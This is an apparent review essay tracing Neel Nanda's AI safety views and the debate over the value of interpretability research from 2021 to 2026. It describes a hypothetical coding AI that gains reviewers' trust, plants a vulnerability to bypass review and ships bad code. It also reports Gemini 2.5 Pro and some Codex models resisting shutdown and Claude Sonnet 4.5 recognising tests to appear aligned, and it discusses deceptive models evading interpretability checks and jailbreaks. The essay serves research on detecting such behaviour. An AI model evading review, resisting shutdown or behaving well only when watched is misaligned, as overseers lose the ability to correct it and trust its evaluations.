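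Their example is a system that writes software and earns a reward for each change its developers put into use. Human reviewers miss subtle faults, so the reward is flawed, and the system learns to pursue accepted changes instead of good code. It takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it, they give it more permissions and watch it less. It then slips in a vulnerability that lets it release code without review, and releases a lot of bad code.

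In this version, a bad proxy becomes dangerous because it leads the system to escape oversight, as the commenter Mau had argued in response to Nanda's post. Nanda had also told Harris that he was unsure about separating power-seeking AI from inner misalignment, because inner misalignment seemed the most likely cause of power-seeking.

Some of the other 2021 categories now have different roles. Debate is one form of "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work that they could not judge alone. Robustness is part of training, and interpretability is a way to strengthen other defences. Deconfusion research has no role in the approach. Shah and colleagues mention agent foundations, the kind of theory that MIRI worked on, as a worthwhile long-term bet, but leave it out because they are not yet confident that it will help. Field-building is not one of their research areas either.

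They make these choices because they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they want safety measures that developers can quickly apply to existing systems. Nanda had listed timelines among four questions that divided researchers, and had left all four open. Shah and colleagues adopt working answers to three of them. They assume that AGI may come soon, that it will come from the current way of building AI, and that capabilities will not jump sharply without a matching jump in computing power or research effort. They leave open the fourth question, how hard alignment will be, and plan both to train an aligned model and to monitor it and restrict its access in case the training fails.

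All this makes the paper a poor substitute for the overview as an introduction. Shah and colleagues say they aim to present only the work they consider most important for a company like theirs, not to survey the field. A newcomer can learn from it what follows from one set of beliefs about AGI, but will learn little about the work of researchers with other beliefs.

### The pressure to form an inside view

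Nanda ends the working draft by discussing how newcomers should choose among the approaches. He had at first assumed that one approach was correct, that most other work was useless, and that he could find the correct one by thinking hard enough. He later decided this was completely wrong. Most researchers seemed to think that most of their colleagues were doing great work, and wanted the field to pursue a range of approaches. So he advised newcomers to choose by comparative advantage, picking whatever reasonable work best suited their skills and interests.

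He still thought that good research requires an inside view, a position that someone has reasoned out themselves rather than adopted from experts. He argued that people do research more easily with a model of the problem they built themselves than with a borrowed one, even if the borrowed one is closer to the truth. He suggested that newcomers start building their own by spending an hour in a quiet place with a blank piece of paper, writing down in as much detail as possible how AI could lead to a catastrophe. As they write, they pay attention to whatever feels speculative or confusing, and then they go back and look for as many flaws in the story as they can.

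The advice to form an inside view had nearly driven Nanda out of the field. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, an essay from his time at Anthropic, he says he took it to mean that he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research was best. Working on something because smart people endorsed it seemed low-status. But the smart people disagreed with each other, so he was trying to solve a problem that most of them must be getting wrong. He became anxious and avoided the subject.

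Nanda found it helpful to realise that he could explore the field without risking much. He took a year out after university and did three internships, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, knowing that he could still go into finance if they went badly. An OpenAI researcher told him that he too had started without clear views and had formed them gradually on the job. When Nanda joined Anthropic, he was not sure it was his best option. A few months later he was still deferring to others on many questions, but did not think this was holding him back much.

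The essay considers four reasons for forming an inside view. Nanda was not convinced by the most obvious one, that it leads to truer beliefs, because he could usually find several people who were smarter than him and had thought about a question for longer, and average their opinions. He gave some weight to the health of the community, because people who defer to each other can count the same opinion more than once. If he believes something because Alice does, and Bob then believes it because both of them do, Bob has counted Alice's opinion twice. But he would put at most 5 per cent of his effort into preventing this. He cared most about motivation, because he finds it hard to work on something he does not believe in. Next was the quality of his research, because a researcher makes many small decisions a day that depend on a sense of what is going on.

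He illustrates the point about research quality with an example of ten good researchers who all believe different things. An outsider who cannot tell which is right should give each a 10 per cent chance, but Nanda says they will achieve more by picking one at random and fully adopting that researcher's views. On average, a tenth of the outsider's effort goes to the correct view whether they pick one or divide their time equally among all ten. The argument therefore depends on people getting more done when they concentrate on one view, which is plausible for research that takes years to learn.

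The example also separates judging whether a line of research is worth doing from understanding the work in detail, which the draft had treated together. Nanda thinks people can rely on others for the judgement, but a researcher needs the detailed understanding to do the work well. He therefore tells newcomers that they can act without forming an inside view. An engineer or research assistant can find someone they trust and do what that person thinks best. He compares forming a view on a research area to doing a PhD, which takes years, and suggests spending perhaps 10 per cent of one's time on big strategic questions in the long run.

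Nanda mainly advises people who do want an inside view to talk to researchers. He asks researchers why, concretely, their work reduces existential risk, then repeats the answer in his own words and asks what he got wrong. This shows him where he is confused, and people find it easier to correct a summary than to teach from scratch. He also recommends trying some research, even for ten hours, instead of only reading and thinking. He still suggests the one-hour exercise, but the task is now to make the case that AI safety is the most important problem to work on, and he says the exercise should be only part of the process.

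Nanda tries hard to think for himself but largely defers to others on big decisions, because he expects that to be more accurate. He warns that it matters whom one defers to, and suggests asking whether those people would find out if they were wrong. He is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, because mathematicians learn whether their proofs work.

By this test, deferring about AGI was riskier than his general argument implies, because researchers had few ways to find out whether their forecasts were wrong. For example, he uses a forecast made with Ajeya Cotra's method to show how views become more detailed while still resting partly on trust, but Cotra shortened her own forecast in 2022. Someone who deferred to her could update too, but only if they kept checking what she thought.

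### Advice on careers and AI companies

When Robert Wiblin interviewed him about careers, Nanda was 26, led a safety team at Google DeepMind and had mentored 50 junior researchers, seven of whom worked at major AI companies. He told Wiblin that one of his most important lessons was "you can just do things". He thinks doing things is a skill that improves with practice. Nanda is a perfectionist, as the unfinished overview suggests, and he once challenged himself to publish a blog post every day for a month to get past this habit.

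He also thought that anyone entering a field should use language models. He finds asking one to summarise a paper too passive, since readers cannot easily tell whether they have understood it. He prefers to summarise the paper to the model in his own words and ask for corrections, much as he used to with researchers. Models tend to flatter the user, so he tells them that someone else wrote the text and wants brutally honest feedback.

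Nanda has no PhD, and he told Wiblin that people are wrong to think they must finish one. He sees a PhD as a place to gain skills, and advises students to leave early if a serious organisation offers them a research job they expect to be better. He persuaded Josh Engels to drop out of an interpretability PhD and join his team, though he admits to being biased. He thinks mentorship matters more. Being a good researcher does not make someone a good supervisor, and the most famous supervisors are often the worst because they have no time. He does see one strong argument for a PhD, which is that students can often work on whatever they like. This may be the best way to learn to set a new research agenda, and he thinks the field still needs people who can.

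Nanda advises people who want to join an AI company to improve safety to have a plan for how they will make a difference there. A few people do this by being good at navigating the organisation or by becoming widely respected experts. He says most of those who improve safety at DeepMind do it by supporting such people, for example by showing that a technique works or by writing the code. This helps because decision makers find it much easier to accept a change that someone has already built. He used to assume that a company would already be doing anything worthwhile that also made money. He now thinks this is very wrong, because most people are busy with today's problems and nobody's whole job is to look for missed opportunities.

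For the same reason, he rejects the common criticism of some safety research for also making models more useful. Safety research aims for models that do what people want, so he is more suspicious of work with no path to being useful, though he makes an exception for work such as testing models for dangerous behaviour. He thinks research should be judged by whether it advances safety more than it advances general capabilities. This standard is more practical than the overview's, which allowed for deconfusion research.

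Wiblin also asked whether people who care about safety should join companies that care less about it. Nanda thinks a few can have a large impact there if they navigate organisations well, make their own opportunities, think independently and can work calmly with people they disagree with on important matters. He said he finds it hard to keep a very different perspective from the people around him, and that anyone who is no better at this than he is probably should not take such a job.

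## Nanda's case for interpretability, 2021 to 2026

Interpretability was Nanda's own field when he wrote the overview, and he classed it as robustly good, meaning useful whichever story of AI risk is true. He gave four reasons. Researchers who can read a network's internals might see whether it has learned the goal its developers intended (the inner alignment problem). Developers who can inspect each other's systems have more reason to trust each other and cooperate. A company could check a finished system one last time before deploying it. And researchers could learn more from a misaligned system by seeing what went wrong inside it.

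### Nineteen theories of impact

In March 2022 Nanda expanded the four reasons to 19 in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), which he wrote in one to three hours. He collected the arguments he had heard for how the research would reduce existential risk, some of which were new to his case. One was that developers could reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons. Another was that people could train a system on a hard task, work out how it does the task and then do it themselves, so that nobody has to deploy the system. A third was that trustworthy AIs of about human ability could use interpretability tools to inspect more powerful ones. In one entry he only asks whether anyone needs a theory of impact for understanding a black box.

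A small discussion group rated the theories out of ten. The highest-rated theory was that interpretability would speed up other alignment research by showing why a model gives misaligned answers. Auditing a model for deception came second, and auditing for misalignment in general came third. Cooperation between developers came last, although it had been one of the four reasons in the overview. Nanda warned readers not to take these off-the-cuff ratings seriously. Still, they suggest that even people who liked the field found some arguments for interpretability much stronger than others.

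General auditing was the most controversial of the highly rated theories. Nanda was keen on inspecting a finished model but doubted that developers could safely use interpretability tools during training. If training rewards a network for passing a tool's checks, the network may learn to fool them. Other members of the group held the opposite view on both points.

Nanda's argument for auditing was that a model normally gets no feedback on how its thoughts look from the inside, so a deceptive model might have flawless outputs and still be easy to read. He said that if sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he would have "no clue" how to think deceptive thoughts without their noticing. The other side replied that someone who expects a scan could learn to prepare thoughts in rare moments of deception and act on them later. They also thought a tool could work well during training even if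 an expert deceiver could beat it, because a network would have to be a clumsy deceiver first, and the tool could steer training away from deception at that stage.

In the comments, Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety approach, objected to auditing. He argued that if the audit finds that a model is fine, the developers could have skipped it. If it finds that the model would kill everyone, they don't deploy it, but a less careful developer builds a similar one and the catastrophe happens anyway. Shah granted that a frightening result might convince others to slow down, but this would help only if people were unsure about the risk beforehand, the evidence persuaded most of them, and the extra time made a difference. Another commenter added that an audit helps directly only if the developers understand the fault well enough to fix it, since trying again would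 probably produce the same fault.

In March 2023 Shah added a note that his comment had understated the value of auditing. If competitors know that a company audits its models thoroughly, they worry less that it will deploy something dangerous, and may be less inclined to race it. Shah had no strong opinion on how large this effect would be. His point is close to the cooperation argument that the discussion group had ranked last.

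### Segerie's criticism

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a much broader attack on the longlist in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He limited his criticism to research on large models such as GPT. He thought it was not at all clear what the end result of the research would look like, and that preventing deception was much more workable than searching for it inside a model. He also rejected the theory that interpretability would help researchers predict future systems, and criticised almost all the other theories on the list in an appendix.

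Richard Ngo, whose course had prompted the overview, commented on Segerie's post that this was the wrong way to judge basic science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. He thought researchers should look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where they can get rapid feedback from reality.

In a later review of his longlist, Nanda wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo's and Shah's responses to Segerie. He thought his main point, that interpretability could help in many ways, basically stood. He went back and forth on whether to think about theories of impact day to day or just try to do good science. Either way, as in the 2021 overview, he preferred keeping several theories in mind to planning backwards from a single fragile one.

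### Why Nanda gave up on high reliability

In May 2025 Nanda published a post disputing an argument he had once believed, that interpretability is the way to find deception reliably because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its own thoughts. He was responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had suggested that looking inside models might let developers systematically block every jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its rules). Nanda first presented the post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable method, but corrected the framing after noticing that Amodei had not claimed this.

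Nanda accepted that tests of behaviour have deep flaws. His complaint was that people who pointed these out did not hold interpretability to the same standard. He gave several reasons to doubt that it would ever be reliable enough:

- The tools miss things. A network can spread one concept across many neurons, which researchers call superposition. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's activity into understandable concepts, always leave some of it unexplained.
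- Nobody knows what is really happening inside a model, so researchers have no answer key against which to measure their progress.
- Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part, but could not be sure.
- Failing to find deception does not prove that there is none. Nobody knows whether understanding 99 per cent of a model would be enough.
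- Most of the best results come from small or outdated models. Applying the methods to larger ones would probably take a lot of AI labour, which adds errors of its own.
- A clever system might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools cannot read it.

Only the last of these reasons directly contradicts the alien analogy, and Nanda still thought that hiding thoughts might be harder than faking outputs. The larger problem is that the analogy assumes sophisticated aliens, while the other reasons all concern the limits of the people doing the reading. A commenter on the longlist made a similar point by replacing the aliens with five-year-olds, whom the commenter felt fairly confident of deceiving.

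One reader of the May post questioned the difficulty of proving a negative, arguing that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might contain the deception. Another reader answered that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. Nanda added that pieces that make sense individually might still do something unexpected together. He thought the idea could help if it were achievable, but doubted that it was.

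He did not think behavioural methods would be highly reliable either, since models can recognise tests and might fake obedience. But he thought researchers could strengthen them a lot by reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), or by editing it so that the model believes it has concluded that it is not in a test. They can also question many copies separately and look for contradictions. Still, Nanda took "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he saw no path to that for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough, perhaps one made by AI researchers.

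He therefore wanted interpretability as one layer among several. A flawed check is still useful if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose a behavioural test misses one deceptive model in ten and an internal test misses three in ten. If the failures are independent, both tests miss only three in a hundred. The benefit shrinks if the same models tend to fool both. Nanda also argued that a method could be worth the investment if it made earlier, weaker systems safer, even if it didn't help with superintelligence. For those weaker systems, though, he probably preferred reading the chain of thought to interpretability, because it seemed easier. A commenter who works on controlling untrusted AI thought it reasonably likely that the most worrying models would reason in a form people cannot read, which would make Nanda's preferred method unavailable.

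### What changed his mind

In a 2025 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda described his change as going "from idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He had been inspired by Chris Olah's discovery of neurons in image models that detect curves, and by his own study of a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. He found from its parameters that the network had learned an elegant method using Fourier transforms. He hoped researchers might eventually understand everything important in a model. He still thinks this was worth trying, but says it has not worked out very well.

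His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, introduced the conversation by saying that the most ambitious vision for interpretability was "probably dead". Nanda was less gloomy. He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one. He did not want the field to shrink.

Part of the evidence came from probes, which are much older than mechanistic interpretability. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without some property, such as containing a harmful request, and fit a simple statistical classifier to tell the two groups apart. They do not need to know what each neuron does. A probe also takes little enough compute to run every time someone uses the model.

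Nanda and his colleagues compared how well probes and sparse autoencoders detected harmful requests, such as for hate speech or help with cybercrime, when the requests were combined with jailbreaks. They tested both methods on jailbreaks that were not used in training. Wiblin described the result as a probe detecting an AI's harmful intentions 99.9 per cent of the time. Nanda said that this was technically true but would impress people more than it should. The probe detected that the user wanted something harmful, not that the model intended harm. The jailbreaks made the model comply without stopping it from representing the request as harmful, so a probe on an earlier layer could still detect that representation. People had also had little chance to attack the probes, as they would if a company relied on them.

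So the figure is almost no evidence of whether probes could catch a deceptive AI. The comparison with sparse autoencoders is more informative. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Nanda's team had expected a classifier built from an autoencoder's understandable concepts to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. One partial exception was a study in which autoencoders seemed better at recognising personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

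Autoencoders did better when researchers did not know what to look for. At Anthropic, Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and had several teams try to discover it. Most succeeded, and a team with a sparse autoencoder won. Nanda's team admired the study but noted that the competing teams had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for these.

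### The December 2025 pivot

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned these lessons into a research policy. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim and began choosing problems on the "critical path", which are those someone has to solve for AGI to go well. Among these, the team picks problems where its skills give it an advantage, even if the work no longer counts as mechanistic interpretability.

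The team starts from a goal that would matter for future systems, such as telling whether they have hidden aims. It then looks for a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that shows whether the work is getting closer to the goal. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations. The scores went up, but nobody could say what a given score meant for safety. A proxy task can also mislead, since a lie detector that only recognises a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a test and miss strategic deception entirely.

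Under the policy, researchers should also try the simplest methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after a request to allow the shutdown, so the team read its chain of thought. The model had also been told to finish a set of maths problems, and the cause seemed to be confusion over which instruction took priority. Once the researchers stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals. The explanation may not cover every system, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

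In the main case study, Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team looked for a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested. The best one, known as a steering vector, came from the difference between the activations on just two contrasting prompts. When the researchers subtracted this vector as the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

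The experiment exposed a serious fault in the tests, but 8 per cent is not a reliable measure of how Sonnet 4.5 would behave outside them. The vector might have carried a concept related to misalignment and so caused some of the bad behaviour itself. Nanda's team did not think this had happened, but thought it important to check. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without causing it to blackmail anyone, so the result depends on which vector researchers choose.

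The case also supports the team's advice less than it first appears to. Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if the model believed it was in real use, rather than with a proxy task. Lindsey considers objective tasks useful for a final check but not very helpful during the research. Nanda's team acknowledges this and attributes the success of Lindsey's team partly to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

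Anthropic was still using interpretability on this problem in 2026, in its audits of Mythos 5.2.

### How much of the "robustly good" argument is left

The pivot narrows the 2021 argument without abandoning it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he was still most convinced by the simple point that people are probably safer if they understand a dangerous thing. His team also allows research driven by curiosity, provided it starts in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks valuable from several perspectives, not just under one theory of impact. Reasoning models and real cases of deception qualify. The team holds projects on tiny language models, which don't qualify, to a higher standard. Nanda applied the word "robustly" to interpretability as a whole in 2021, and he now applies a similar test to each project.

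The new policy also depends more on what AGI will be like. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, and particularly values work that produces results within two to five years. It argues that quick feedback would be useful even if AGI were 20 years away. But someone who expects a very different kind of AI has less reason to accept the team's choice of problems than the overview's case for interpretability.

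### Objections to the pivot

Ngo made the best-known objection in a comment under the post. He wrote that for the most important breakthroughs, it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change (much the same as a theory of impact) in advance. Newton and Darwin, he argued, could not have predicted how their work would change the world, especially before they had done it, and would have been worse off considering only plans that might work within ten years. He had used essentially the same argument to defend interpretability against Segerie, and Nanda had largely agreed with it then.

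Ngo also feared that research meant to fix models would drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations were almost the only parts of AI safety that seemed "robustly good" to him, because they aim at principled understanding. Shah replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that many people think such work can greatly reduce the risk from AI. Another respondent, apparently Nanda, agreed. He did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, and was unsure whether pursuing a major shift in understanding would reduce risk even more or waste a lot of time.

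Nanda's team had already accepted in the post that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and wanted some of the field to pursue it. But the team thought researchers already did too much of this work because they enjoy it, and suggested stopping to reassess after about two weeks. Ngo's examples of Newton and Darwin don't settle how much is too much, because both are famous for curiosity that led to discoveries. A fair estimate would also have to count the people whose curiosity produced nothing.

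David Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, made a similar case with the story of Galileo. Venetian glassmakers were already producing spectacles, and a telescope had obvious military uses, but Galileo pointed his at the sky and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text. With that correction, the example supports choosing a deep question more than exploring without a goal. Bau also differs on what interpretability is for. He thinks its most important purpose is to expand human understanding in a world full of AI, and ranks detecting deception lower.

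A more direct challenge came from Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI who shares the aim of making AGI safe. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning when models change, while one that researchers understand is more likely to last, or at least to fail with some warning. He also denies that ambitious interpretability work lacks good feedback. For example, researchers can disable everything outside the small part of a network that supposedly explains a behaviour and see whether the behaviour persists.

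Gao reports progress by this standard. A well-known 2022 study needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it did this by training new models designed to be easier to understand, and the method itself cannot scale to the most powerful models. Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of progress left to measure, but it also fits the DeepMind team's view that full understanding is far off.

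*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to combine the two approaches. Researchers would train an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, but force it to pass the information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. This training would push the assistant to understand the whole model, and people could test its answers. The proposal develops an idea from Nanda's longlist, that AIs could do the interpreting.

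*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* cautions that such assistants may be useful without giving anyone an understanding of the mechanism. Nanda's team would accept this if the assistant did well on a good proxy task. But a future model could differ from today's in a way that makes the assistant's answers wrong, and people who had never understood the mechanism would find the errors hard to notice.
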